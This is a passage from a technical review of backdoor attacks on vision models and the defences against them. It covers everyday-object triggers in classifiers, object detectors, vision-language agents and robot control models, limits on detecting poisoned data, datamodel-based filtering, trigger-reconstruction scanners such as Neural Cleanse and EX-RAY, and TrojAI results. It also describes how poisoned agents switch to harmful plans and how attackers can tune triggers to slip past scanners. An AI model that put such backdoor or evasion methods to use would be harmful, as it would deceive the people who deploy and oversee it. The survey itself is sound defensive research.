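In nearly three quarters of the photographs with wheels, the highlighted region missed the wheel completely. Heat maps are imprecise, but the most likely explanation is that the network often used something else, such as the vehicle. With jeans, it could have used the person wearing them. Dropping "man" and "woman" from the list of triggers doesn't prevent this if people are more common in the photographs with jeans than in those without. Comparing photographs of people in jeans and people in other trousers would show how much the jeans contribute.

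At least one defence is designed for everyday objects. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025; first presented in 2021) describes a method that detects a backdoor and names the object that triggers it, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct object was among the method's five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying every candidate. The method chooses from a prepared list of things people wear on their faces and heads, and a list of everything that might appear in an ImageNet photograph would be far longer.

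### Object detectors and vision-language models

A backdoor can make an object detector mislabel objects, miss them, or report ones that aren't there. In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), the trigger was an everyday object that made the detector miss people. The researchers tested four detectors on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames and found that the trigger worked despite changes in distance, angle and lighting. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on backdoors in object detectors as being at an early stage.

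More recently, *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes object detector backdoors triggered by a mug. The backdoors have six effects, one of which is to make the detector label other objects in the picture "person". With the mug placed at many different positions in the image, this worked for 82.6% of objects on average. The average success rate across all six effects was 91.35%, compared with 20.54% for an older method trained with its trigger in a single position. Detection without the mug became slightly worse in most cases, but for one effect the standard accuracy score fell from 72.24 to 64.44.

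The mug is a real object, but the researchers digitally inserted photographs of it into other pictures, so it resembles a pasted patch more than a fork that was already on the table. They poisoned 30% of the training data to produce wrong labels and 70% to make objects go undetected. The trigger was one particular mug, and COCO, their training dataset, has a class for cups. The success rates don't show whether other cups would also activate the backdoor, though this affects how easily it could stay hidden. The main experiments include no defences.

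Evidence is mixed on whether digitally inserted triggers also work as real objects. In the face study, networks trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to people wearing real ones. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work in which artificial triggers transferred poorly to the physical world, for instance to traffic signs. Photographs of a real object may transfer better than artificial patterns, which would fit both results.

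Everyday objects have practical drawbacks as triggers. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of traffic signs, notes that a physical trigger affects every target in view and that someone has to remove it afterwards. It also notes that few studies had examined physical backdoors in vision-language models.

Since then, *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) has used things visible in ordinary photographs as triggers for such models. Like relabelling, this changes no pixels. *BEAT* (2025) concerns agents that use a vision-language model to plan and carry out tasks in several steps. When a certain object comes into view, the agent switches to a harmful plan and continues with it. According to *BEAT*, such triggers are difficult to plant because an object's appearance changes so much with viewpoint and lighting.

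### Robots that respond to an object in the scene

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, planted backdoors, called GoBA, that make the robot pursue a different goal when the trigger object is in view. *AttackVLA* (2025) combined an object with a phrase in the instruction and tested the combination in simulation and on physical robots.

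Such a backdoor is hard to notice from the robot's behaviour, because reaching for the wrong object involves the same kinds of movement as reaching for the right one. *TMT* (October 2026) compares eleven methods for detecting this while the robot works. Its own method learns from ordinary runs what the model's internal features look like and how they change from layer to layer, and raises an alarm when either departs too far from the usual pattern. The table shows results in simulation for GoBA, with a box as the trigger. TrustVLA is another recent defence for robot models, and ReDiffuser is a method for recognising unusual situations that *TMT* adapts to detect backdoors.

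| Method | Familiar tasks: detected | Familiar tasks: false alarms | New tasks: detected | New tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 80.4% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| TrustVLA | 18.6% | 22.2% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| ReDiffuser | 69.0% | 4.4% | 15.1% | 0.3% |
| TMT | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% |

"Familiar" means that the methods had already seen ordinary runs of the same tasks. Although STRIP drops from 80.4% to 4.0% on new tasks, its AUC, the ranking measure also used for Spurious ImageNet, hardly changes, from 0.949 to 0.940. STRIP still separates the two kinds of run, but its alarm threshold, which was set on other tasks, is far too strict. A better way of setting the threshold might recover much of the loss. The STRIP figure for jeans is also 4.0%, but no AUC is given, so the cause could be either the threshold or a failure to separate the runs.

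TMT outperforms the other methods by a wide margin, but there are two reasons for caution. The paper describes the comparison as "post-hoc", so the researchers may not have settled all the details before they saw results. TMT also selects which layers to monitor only after catching and confirming one backdoor incident on a familiar task, which gives it an advantage on new tasks that a defender wouldn't have at the start.

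On a real robot arm, TMT detected every run with the trigger on two new tasks and gave no false alarms. RND, an older general method for recognising unfamiliar inputs, did equally well. The test on the real robot was evidently easier than the one in simulation, where RND had detected only 0.6% of the runs with the trigger on new tasks. The researchers left out STRIP because it runs the model several times for each decision, which took too long on the robot.

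They also tried to remove the backdoor by further training. With the trigger in view, the robot's success rate at its original task rose from 0.4% to 94.8%, and without the trigger it fell by only 0.4 points. But this training needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, so a defender must already know which object is the trigger.

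## Whether poisoned images can be told from ordinary training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures treat poisoned images as outliers, and neither protected networks against triggers such as jeans and doormats. Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that better outlier detection can't solve this problem in general. Outlier detection comes from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and that an adversary chooses the rest. No one has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed. Without one, they argue, nothing in the data distinguishes a trigger from the features that were already there.

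### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

In the first of their three examples, they generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs, leaving the labels unchanged. A network trained on these images tended to classify other things as cats when they pasted a hat onto them. The labels are all correct, and a photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but possible.

The second example needs no change to the training data. Most photographs in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class show a small yellow ball. In their blog post, also called *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the researchers report that adding a small yellow circle to other photographs reliably makes the classifier label them "tennis ball".

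A 2019 study of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes, found artificial patterns that made untampered networks label most images "deer". Some of these patterns looked like antlers, which appear in most of the deer photographs.

The researchers give no success rates for the hats or the yellow circle, so these examples show that such triggers exist but not how strong they are. The examples also differ from each other, and from the fork and the bird feeder, in ways that affect detection.

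| Trigger | Answer | Training images | Labels | Relation to the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | Cat | Some edited | True | Unrelated before the editing |
| Fork | Cicada | Unedited | Some false | Unrelated |
| Yellow circle | Tennis ball | Unedited | True | Looks like the class object |
| Antlers | Deer | Unedited | True | Part of the class object |
| Bird feeder | Hummingbird | Unedited | True | Often appears with the class object |

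"Tennis ball" is a valid label for a photograph of a dog next to a real tennis ball, and a network that gives this label has detected the class object rather than something that accompanies it. The yellow circle causes a misclassification because it looks like a ball, and antlers are part of a deer. Neither is a spurious feature like the feeder, which would have been a closer parallel to the fork.

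Khaddaj and colleagues write that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. It doesn't count if a backdoor has to be a link that someone planted, and of their three examples, only the hats involve tampering. The broader definition makes sense for studying how an attacker could fool the network, but finding out whether someone tampered with the data requires the narrower one.

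### False labels as a clue

The fork backdoor is easier to find than the hats in one respect, because its labels are false. Casper and colleagues relabelled roughly 854 fork photographs as "cicada", and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 original training images, so at least about two in five of the images labelled "cicada" showed no cicada. Someone who looked at ten random images from each of the 1,000 classes would have an over 99% chance of seeing at least one image falsely labelled "cicada".

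The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends this kind of label check against mislabelled poison but warns that correctly labelled poison can pass it. The check relies on knowing what a cicada looks like. That knowledge is very safe to rely on, but it comes from outside the dataset, so the check doesn't refute the argument about indistinguishable features.

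An attacker could avoid the check by adding real, correctly labelled photographs of cicadas next to forks, as in the hat example but with nothing pasted in. The only unusual feature would be how often forks appear with cicadas, and untampered datasets also contain objects that appear unusually often, such as the feeders in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs. The images and labels alone could hardly show whether someone had planted the link deliberately, though records of where the photographs came from might.

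### A proof that no detector works for every attack

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give a formal result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They consider a detector that takes $N$ training images and tests whether an attacker replaced some of them. Half of the datasets are poisoned, so guessing is wrong half the time. The detector has the exact distribution of clean images but not the distribution of poisoned ones.

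The proof requires the two distributions to be at least $1-\beta$ apart in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image. For the detector's error to stay at or below $\alpha$ for every such pair, the training set must satisfy

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+\big(\beta|\mathcal X|-1\big)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}},$$

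where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible images. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, images of the usual ImageNet size require at least $10^{181252}$ training examples, and CIFAR-10 images at least $10^{3697}$. ImageNet has about $10^6$.

A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose clean images are random noise, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret fraction $\beta = 0.1\%$ of the $|\mathcal X|$ possible noise images. Each poisoned image looks as random as a clean one, so the detector can notice the poisoning only when an image repeats, which takes about $\sqrt{\beta|\mathcal X|}$ images.

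The theorem rules out a detector that works for every kind of data and every attack, but Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. Photographs are not random noise, and the theorem doesn't make the fork backdoor hard to find. A clean dataset would almost never contain a fork photograph labelled "cicada", so a detector given the clean distribution would need only a few of them to detect the attack. The proof and the three examples therefore both support the conclusion that every working defence relies on an assumption about the data or the attack.

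### Assumptions behind existing defences

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions, which the creators of the defences often leave unstated, and explain how each can fail.

Outlier methods rely on poisoned and clean images forming distinct groups in the network's features. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned images that mix with the clean ones. When the trigger is a fork, the groups may overlap even if the attacker does not do this, because many correctly labelled images also contain forks.

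Other defences make assumptions about the trigger's shape or size. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is a small change, but a hat can be large without looking suspicious.

*Inverse self-paced learning* (ISPL), a defence from 2021, assumes that training on poisoned images does not make the network more accurate on clean ones. Correctly labelled poison can break this assumption, since a photograph of a cat in a hat still helps a network learn to recognise cats. Photographs of forks relabelled as cicadas fit the assumption better, because they don't help the network recognise cicadas and their labels contradict those of other fork photographs.

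How much harm the poison does may also depend on the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses simple classifiers on artificial data and finds that clean accuracy rises as the trigger in the training data becomes stronger, where strength is the size of the added pattern. Tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same tendency. A defence that looks for harm may therefore find less evidence when the trigger is conspicuous.

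The last assumption is that a network can reach good accuracy using only features that appear in more clean images than the attacker can alter. Some defences rely on this to guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed, but many useful features appear in only a few images. One such defence divides the training images among many networks and takes a majority vote, so that each poisoned image can affect only one vote. To outvote 854 false labels in the worst case, it would need more than 1,708 networks. Each would have about 750 ImageNet photographs to train on, fewer than one per class.

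### Measuring the strength of a feature

Since a defence has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To make this precise, they define a feature as a function $\phi$ that equals 1 if an image has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The *support* of the feature is the set of training examples that have the property,

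$$\Phi(S)=\{(x,y)\in S:\ \phi(x)=1\},$$

where $S$ is the training set, $x$ an image and $y$ its label.

Next they consider training many networks on random subsets $S'$ of the training set. For an example $z$, the *margin* $f(z;S')$ is the logit of its label minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the network gives that label. A poisoned image with a false label carries the target class as its label, so a positive margin on it means that the backdoor works. The *output function* is the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ such examples were in the training subset and $z$ itself was not:

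$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\ \mathbb E_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\ \big|\ |\Phi(S')|=k,\ z\notin S'\big].$$

The *strength* of the feature is the change in this average when the subset contains one more example with the feature:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

The following numbers are invented. They compare a planted red square with grass, a common feature that has little effect.

| Training examples with the feature, $k$ | Average margin, red square | Average margin, grass |
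|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

At $k=2$, the red square has a strength of 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and grass has a strength of 0.1. At $k=3$, the red square's strength falls to 0.2 because the network has nearly finished learning it.

If the trigger appears in $p$ training examples and each subset contains a share $\alpha$ of the training set (not the error rate $\alpha$ above), a subset will contain about $\alpha p$ examples with the trigger. The formal assumption is that at $k=\alpha p$ the trigger is stronger, by some margin $\delta>0$, than every other feature that also appears in $p$ examples.

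Khaddaj and colleagues support this assumption by noting that a backdoor has to work. The average margin on images with the trigger is low without poisoning and high with it, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. In the table it rises by 5.2 over four steps, so at least one step must raise it by 1.3 or more. But the assumption requires a steep rise at $\alpha p$ in particular, and this reasoning doesn't show that the rise is steep there.

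They also argue that a feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to report the planted one first. This is reasonable if the goal is to remove weaknesses from a network, but it means the method may flag untouched photographs when used to look for tampering.

### Finding the strongest feature with datamodels

The formulas above can measure a feature only if someone already knows which images contain it. To search for an unknown feature, Khaddaj and colleagues use *datamodels*, introduced in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel predicts how a network will do on one example from the list of images in its training set. It gives each training image $i$ a weight $w_{zi}$ and adds up the weights of the images included:

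$$\mathbb E[f(z;S')]\approx\sum_{i\in S'}w_{zi}.$$

On CIFAR-10 this means 50,000 weights for each of the 50,000 training examples, or 2.5 billion in all. The researchers estimate the weights by training 100,000 networks on random subsets and recording the margins.

The strength of any feature then follows from the weights:

$$s_\phi(\alpha p)\approx\frac1p\sum_{z\in\Phi(S)}\left(\frac1p\sum_{i\in\Phi(S)}w_{zi}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi(S)}w_{zi}\right),$$

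where $n$ is the size of the training set. The expression in brackets is the average weight of images with the feature minus the average weight of images without it. The subtraction is necessary because all subsets have the same size, so one more image with the feature means one fewer without it. If the two averages are 0.004 and 0.0001, replacing 100 ordinary images with images that have the feature raises the margin by about 0.39.

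Images with a strong trigger help the network learn each other's labels, so they form a block of unusually large weights in the table of 2.5 billion. To find the trigger, the method looks for the set of images whose weights have the largest total. Finding the best set exactly would take far too long, so the method starts with a random set and swaps images in and out as long as this raises the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten set sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. Images that often end up in the final sets get high scores. The defence then removes the 10% of training images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

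Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best set consists exactly of the poisoned images if $\delta>2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the datamodels' average squared error and $C$ is a constant. With $p=750$ poisoned images among $n=50{,}000$, $\delta$ would have to exceed about 22,000 times $C\sqrt\varepsilon$. Their experiments show that datamodels track the trigger's strength well, but they don't show that this inequality holds. The proof also applies only to the best set, which the search by swapping may not find.

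### Eight tests on CIFAR-10

They tested the method on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and one version took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. The triggers were small patterns, such as a black three-by-three-pixel square in a corner.

In settings 1 to 4, the poisoned images had false labels. In settings 5 to 8, the researchers added the trigger only to images of the target class and kept the true labels. They also altered these images slightly in settings 5 and 6 to make the real object harder for a network to use. The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger, where an answer is correct if it matches the real object's label.

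| Setting | Labels of poisoned images | Poisoned share | No defence | Datamodel method | ISPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 1.5% | 19.90% | 85.06% | 86.15% |
| 2 | False | 5% | 12.92% | 83.13% | 85.82% |
| 3 | False | 1.5% | 49.57% | 84.11% | 85.57% |
| 4 | False | 5% | 10.67% | 83.72% | 85.18% |
| 5 | True | 1.5% | 75.58% | 83.72% | 85.89% |
| 6 | True | 5% | 41.89% | 84.79% | 86.11% |
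| 7 | True | 5% | 71.68% | 84.02% | 82.31% |
| 8 | True | 10% | 52.08% | 84.66% | 71.27% |

The datamodel method brings accuracy on images with the trigger close to the 86% to 87% that the networks reach on clean images. ISPL does slightly better in the first six settings and reduces clean accuracy far less. The datamodel method does better in settings 7 and 8, where the poisoned images have true labels and are unaltered apart from the trigger. Its lead in setting 8 is 13 points.

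The method lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points, compared with less than one point for ISPL. Part of the loss probably comes from discarding so many clean images. In setting 1, 750 images are poisoned but the method removes 5,000, so at least 85% of the removed images are clean.

The assumption failed at first in setting 2. To check it, the researchers used the weights to estimate the trigger's strength at every training image and measured how well these estimates separated poisoned images from clean ones. The AUC was between 0.970 and 0.999 in seven settings but only 0.609 in setting 2. Setting 2 had 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half of the training set contained about 1,250, which was enough for the networks to learn the trigger fully. Adding one more poisoned image then changed nothing, as at the bottom of the invented table, so the trigger's measured strength was close to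 zero even though the backdoor was very effective.

When the researchers trained the networks on 30% of the images instead of half, the AUC rose to 0.993, and the table shows this corrected result. They found the problem by looking at the strength of a trigger they had planted themselves. A real defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so they would have to try several subset sizes without being able to check which was right. The researchers also removed 20% of the images in this setting because they knew it contained many poisoned ones.

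### From black squares to forks

Khaddaj and colleagues do not report running their method on the hats or any other everyday object. Forks differ from the tested patterns in several ways, not all of which make detection harder.

The method can detect a trigger even when the trigger's success rate is low. Without a defence, the triggers in settings 5 and 7 changed the label to the target class only 15.7% and 26.1% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the fork, but the AUC of the strength estimates was still 0.999 and 0.970. However, these triggers were small fixed patterns, and every training image that showed one had the target label.

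Forks also appear in many correctly labelled photographs, and the definition of support includes all of them. In the invented dataset from earlier sections, 867 of 3,874 fork photographs carry the false label "cicada". Suppose adding one fork photograph to the training set raises the margin by 0.010 on those 867 and lowers it by 0.002 on the other 3,007. The average change over all fork photographs is about 0.0007, so the fork would count as a weak feature despite its clear effect on the mislabelled photographs.

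The search may avoid this problem because it doesn't need the images in a set to share a visible object. The 867 mislabelled photographs are a possible set, and each of them helps the network label the others "cicada". The correctly labelled forks would still weaken the link, but they wouldn't have to be part of the set.

Competition from ordinary classes could be a more serious problem. The paper gives a rare breed of dog as an example of a strong feature, because adding one more photograph of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it. The formal assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of images. In CIFAR-10 each class has 5,000 training images, far more than the 750 poisoned ones in setting 1, but in ImageNet each class has between 732 and 1,300, about as many as the 854 relabelled forks. The photographs of one breed could therefore form a set of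 similar size that scores higher than the forks. In the network that Casper and colleagues trained, the fork also competes with 15 other triggers, including a smiley patch that is probably much stronger.

Using the method on ImageNet would also take a lot of computation. The table of weights would have about 1.6 trillion entries, and each of the many networks would take far longer than 40 seconds to train. The researchers mention in their blog post that other ways of estimating the influence of training images, such as TRAK, could replace datamodels.

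Even where it works, the method doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned a dataset. It always removes a fixed share of the images (20% in setting 2 and 10% in the others), so it would remove the same share from an unpoisoned dataset, perhaps including many tennis balls. All eight test datasets were poisoned. Pichler and colleagues criticise backdoor research in general for rarely reporting false alarms on clean networks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, raises the related concern that natural weaknesses of clean networks could set off backdoor detectors.

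Poisoned images are easier to find once someone has seen the backdoor cause a misclassification. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that starts from a test image with the trigger and looks for the training images responsible for the network's answer. With an artificial trigger in 1% of the training set, it found nearly all of the relevant poisoned images, while methods based on influence estimates did poorly. Someone who noticed the network classifying a photograph of a fork as a cicada could start from that error. The relabelled forks should be easy to recognise among the images the method returns, because a photograph of a table setting would not normally affect the score for an insect.

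## Whether a scan of a finished model can tell planted triggers from natural features

Someone who downloads a finished network usually doesn't get its training images, so they can't check those for false labels and can only examine the network itself, perhaps with a few correctly labelled photographs to test it on. Much of the research on such scans comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. In its competition, teams received collections of networks and had to identify those with planted backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger reconstruction, which works backwards from the network to the trigger, arguably the most successful approach. The method's main weakness is that clean networks also respond to some natural features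 as if they were triggers.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, describes a trigger by a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern $\delta$, which replaces them. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. For each class $t$, the method looks for a small trigger that sends all the test images to that class. In outline, it minimises

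$$\mathbb E_x\big[L(f(x'),t)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert .$$

The loss $L$ is high when the network $f$ gives class $t$ a low probability, $\lVert m\rVert$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the loss and the mask size. Suppose a network has ten classes, and the search has to change only 9 pixels to reach "cicada" but 60 to 80 to reach each of the other nine. Neural Cleanse would then flag "cicada" as the likely target class of a backdoor.

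A scan can tell planted triggers from natural ones only if the planted ones are small and the natural ones are large. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an untampered ImageNet network with a small natural trigger. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of hummingbird photographs makes the network label 78% of them "junco", another bird. The patch resembles a junco's eye and beak, which the network presumably uses to recognise real juncos.

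Such false alarms are likely when two classes are similar. The networks in the second TrojAI round classified artificial traffic signs. One clean network had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling one symbol was enough to change the label. Both Neural Cleanse and ABS, a faster scanner of the same type, reported a backdoor.

The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that looks only for small triggers would miss some of them. But when ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the 552 clean networks. Neural Cleanse flagged 180 of the 276 networks with a polygon backdoor (65%) and 332 of the clean ones (60%), so a warning from it was very weak evidence of a backdoor. The paper's table lists 252 networks with a polygon backdoor, but its accuracy figures fit 276.

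### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

EX-RAY checks triggers that another scanner has reconstructed. Liu and colleagues reason that a natural trigger consists of features that ordinarily separate the source class from the target class, while a planted trigger consists mostly of other features.

To find the separating features, they split the network at a late layer. Let $g(x)$ be the features of image $x$ at that layer and $h$ the rest of the network. They look for the smallest mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, that swaps the labels of an image $x_V$ from the source class $V$ and an image $x_T$ from the target class $T$:

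$$h\big(M\odot g(x_T)+(1-M)\odot g(x_V)\big)=T,$$
$$h\big(M\odot g(x_V)+(1-M)\odot g(x_T)\big)=V.$$

With hummingbirds and juncos, the first line copies the selected features from a junco into a hummingbird, and the second line does the reverse. The same mask has to work for a set of randomly paired photographs. Both directions are necessary because a trigger can suppress features of the source class as well as add features of the target class.

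The method computes one mask, $M_1$, from photographs of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from photographs of the source class with and without the reconstructed trigger. It classifies the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i\min(M_{1i},M_{2i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1i},\ \sum_i M_{2i}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, let $M_1$ be (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). If $M_2$ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), the overlap is 1.5, as large as the smaller mask, so the trigger counts as natural. If $M_2$ is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), there is no overlap, and the trigger looks planted. Because the optimisation can find different masks for the same difference, a trigger also counts as natural if each mask can replace the other and still swap more than 80% of the labels.

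### How often EX-RAY is wrong

Liu and colleagues let ABS search for fairly large triggers, so that it would miss few backdoors, and then used EX-RAY to remove false alarms. The table shows how many networks were flagged before and after this step.

| Networks and triggers | With backdoor | Clean | ABS: correct | ABS: false alarms | With EX-RAY: correct | With EX-RAY: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
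| TrojAI round 2, polygon | 276 | 552 | 254 | 218 | 198 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 2, image filter | 276 | 552 | 260 | 293 | 204 | 32 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygon | 252 | 504 | 235 | 208 | 200 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3, image filter | 252 | 504 | 213 | 334 | 149 | 39 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon | 143 | 504 | 137 | 355 | 105 | 53 |
| TrojAI round 4, image filter | 361 | 504 | 331 | 376 | 242 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

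In the TrojAI rounds, EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms but also dismissed 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. Together, ABS and EX-RAY missed 21% to 41% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3% to 11% of the clean ones.

These false alarm rates would still be a problem if backdoors were rare. If 1 in every 100 networks had a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 networks at the round 2 rates for polygons would find 72 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 340 false alarms. The researchers also chose the limits on trigger size using the same networks they used to measure these rates. On hidden test sets, however, the combination reached an AUC of about 0.90 in all three rounds, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for ABS alone.

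EX-RAY can mistake a planted trigger for a natural feature when the trigger resembles something that already separates the two classes. In one backdoored network, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and EX-RAY classified it as natural.

### When the planted trigger is an object

Liu and colleagues also tested two kinds of planted trigger that resemble objects, each on five backdoored and 20 clean networks trained on CIFAR-10. One trigger was a combination of two objects, such as a car and an airplane, with the target class "bird". The other was the reflection of a whole picture, such as a triangular sign, as if photographed through glass. ABS alone flagged every backdoored network, but it also flagged all 20 clean networks in the combination test and 17 in the reflection test. Adding EX-RAY reduced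 these false alarms to 4 and 3, respectively, and every backdoored network was still flagged.

Ten backdoored networks is a small sample, but the result makes sense. The reconstructed trigger for "bird" had wheels, which don't normally distinguish birds from other classes. A fork doesn't help to recognise a cicada either, so EX-RAY should classify a reconstructed fork as planted. Nobody appears to have tested this on a backdoor made by relabelling. The scanner would also have to reconstruct the fork first, and Neural Cleanse flagged the correct class in only 16% of networks with triggers such as jeans and doormats.

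EX-RAY measures whether a trigger resembles the target class, which is only indirect evidence of who or what caused the link. A bird feeder could lead to the opposite mistake from the red polygon. Most hummingbird photographs show no feeder, so the smallest mask that separates hummingbirds from bees may leave it out. If a scanner reconstructed a feeder from a clean network, EX-RAY might classify it as planted. EX-RAY would probably do better with the red cars that a network classified as fiddler crabs, because the two masks should overlap if the network represents cars and crabs with the same features.

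An attacker who knows about EX-RAY can also make the trigger's features resemble those of the target class during training. Liu and colleagues tried this with one backdoored network and 20 clean ones. They could still detect the backdoor, but at the strongest setting that left the network usable, 65% of the clean networks were also flagged. The backdoored network's accuracy at that setting was 82%, down from 89% at the weakest, and the drop might attract attention.

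### Backdoor-like weaknesses in downloaded models

Other studies set out to find natural triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reported 315 of them in 56 models that nobody was known to have tampered with, while existing scanners found at most 65. The later version of the same work, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), also reports 315 triggers but gives the number of models as 54, of which 40 classify images and 14 process text.

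A weakness counts only if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger produces the intended wrong label, the same trigger works on most inputs, and a person can still recognise the original content. Since a computer can't easily check the last condition, the researchers approximate it by limiting the size of the change. They sort the weaknesses in image models into four classes by how they measure this size. The success rates in the examples below are averages over 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the highest rate among the target classes tried for each network.

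| Class | What must stay small | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Number of changed pixels | Patch | 88.3% |
| II | Total change to the pixels | Faint, noise-like pattern | 95.5% |
| III | Largest change to any one pixel | Reflection | 79.7% |
| IV | Change in the image's features | Colour filter | 68.0% |

Neural Cleanse found 24 weaknesses, ABS found 53, and a third scanner, Pixel, found 65. All of these were Class I, the type that the scanners were built to find. Tao and colleagues found 315 partly because they searched for more types. Their count is not the total number of weaknesses in the models, because they tried only a few randomly chosen target classes for each type.

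Some of these weaknesses are very effective. In an ordinary ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the target label for 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. A planted patch in another network, by comparison, covered 4.6%. Other cases are less convincing. One type of trigger, which replaces half of the picture with part of another, worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues say this is not surprising. A person probably wouldn't always give such a picture its original label.

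The main text of the 2024 version gives no count of how many of the 315 look like objects, though some do. All of them came from optimisation, like the synthetic patches SNAFUE starts from, so none was an ordinary object found in a photograph. One trigger looks like part of an airplane, and a patch made for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, shows features of the target class. A patch made for a ResNet-50 with the same two classes looks like random pixels. The transformer's patch also worked on the ResNet-50 for 72.4% of images, while patches made for the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. This suggests that recognisable triggers may depend more on the data and less on one network's peculiarities, but it is a single comparison.

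### Clean networks in the TrojAI competition

Reese and colleagues took each team's best entry in a round and looked for clean networks that at least half of these entries had misjudged. Over 12 rounds, which included text models as well as image classifiers, they found 126 among 1,730 clean networks, or about 7%. In round 2, ABS alone had flagged hundreds of clean networks in the training set, but at least half of the best entries misjudged only 2 of the 72 clean networks in the test set. The teams' best methods evidently avoided most such errors.

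In several rounds, the misjudged clean networks had more adversarial training than the other clean ones. This is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, IARPA had introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training helped only when it was strong enough to reduce accuracy considerably. However, Reese and colleagues did not establish that it caused the mistakes, or even that the misjudged networks contained natural triggers.

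They looked for such triggers directly in round 11 by optimising patches for both clean and backdoored networks. The small patches covered 5% to 15% of a traffic sign, like the planted polygons. Some patches for backdoored networks reproduced the planted trigger's effect. After the researchers removed these, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. They conclude that natural weaknesses are less severe and did not distort the competition's results.

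This difference in strength can't serve as a general test because it doesn't hold for the ImageNet patch with a success rate of 93.8%. That network had ordinary training, while the round 11 networks had some adversarial training and were trained on images with effects such as rain and fog. Planted triggers also aren't always strong, as the fork shows.

The round 11 tests included one patch that showed a real type of object, a traffic sign the network had not learned to recognise. When this patch was small, its success rate was almost always below 10%. The optimised patterns succeeded more often at every size, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often an unoptimised object would cause the same error.

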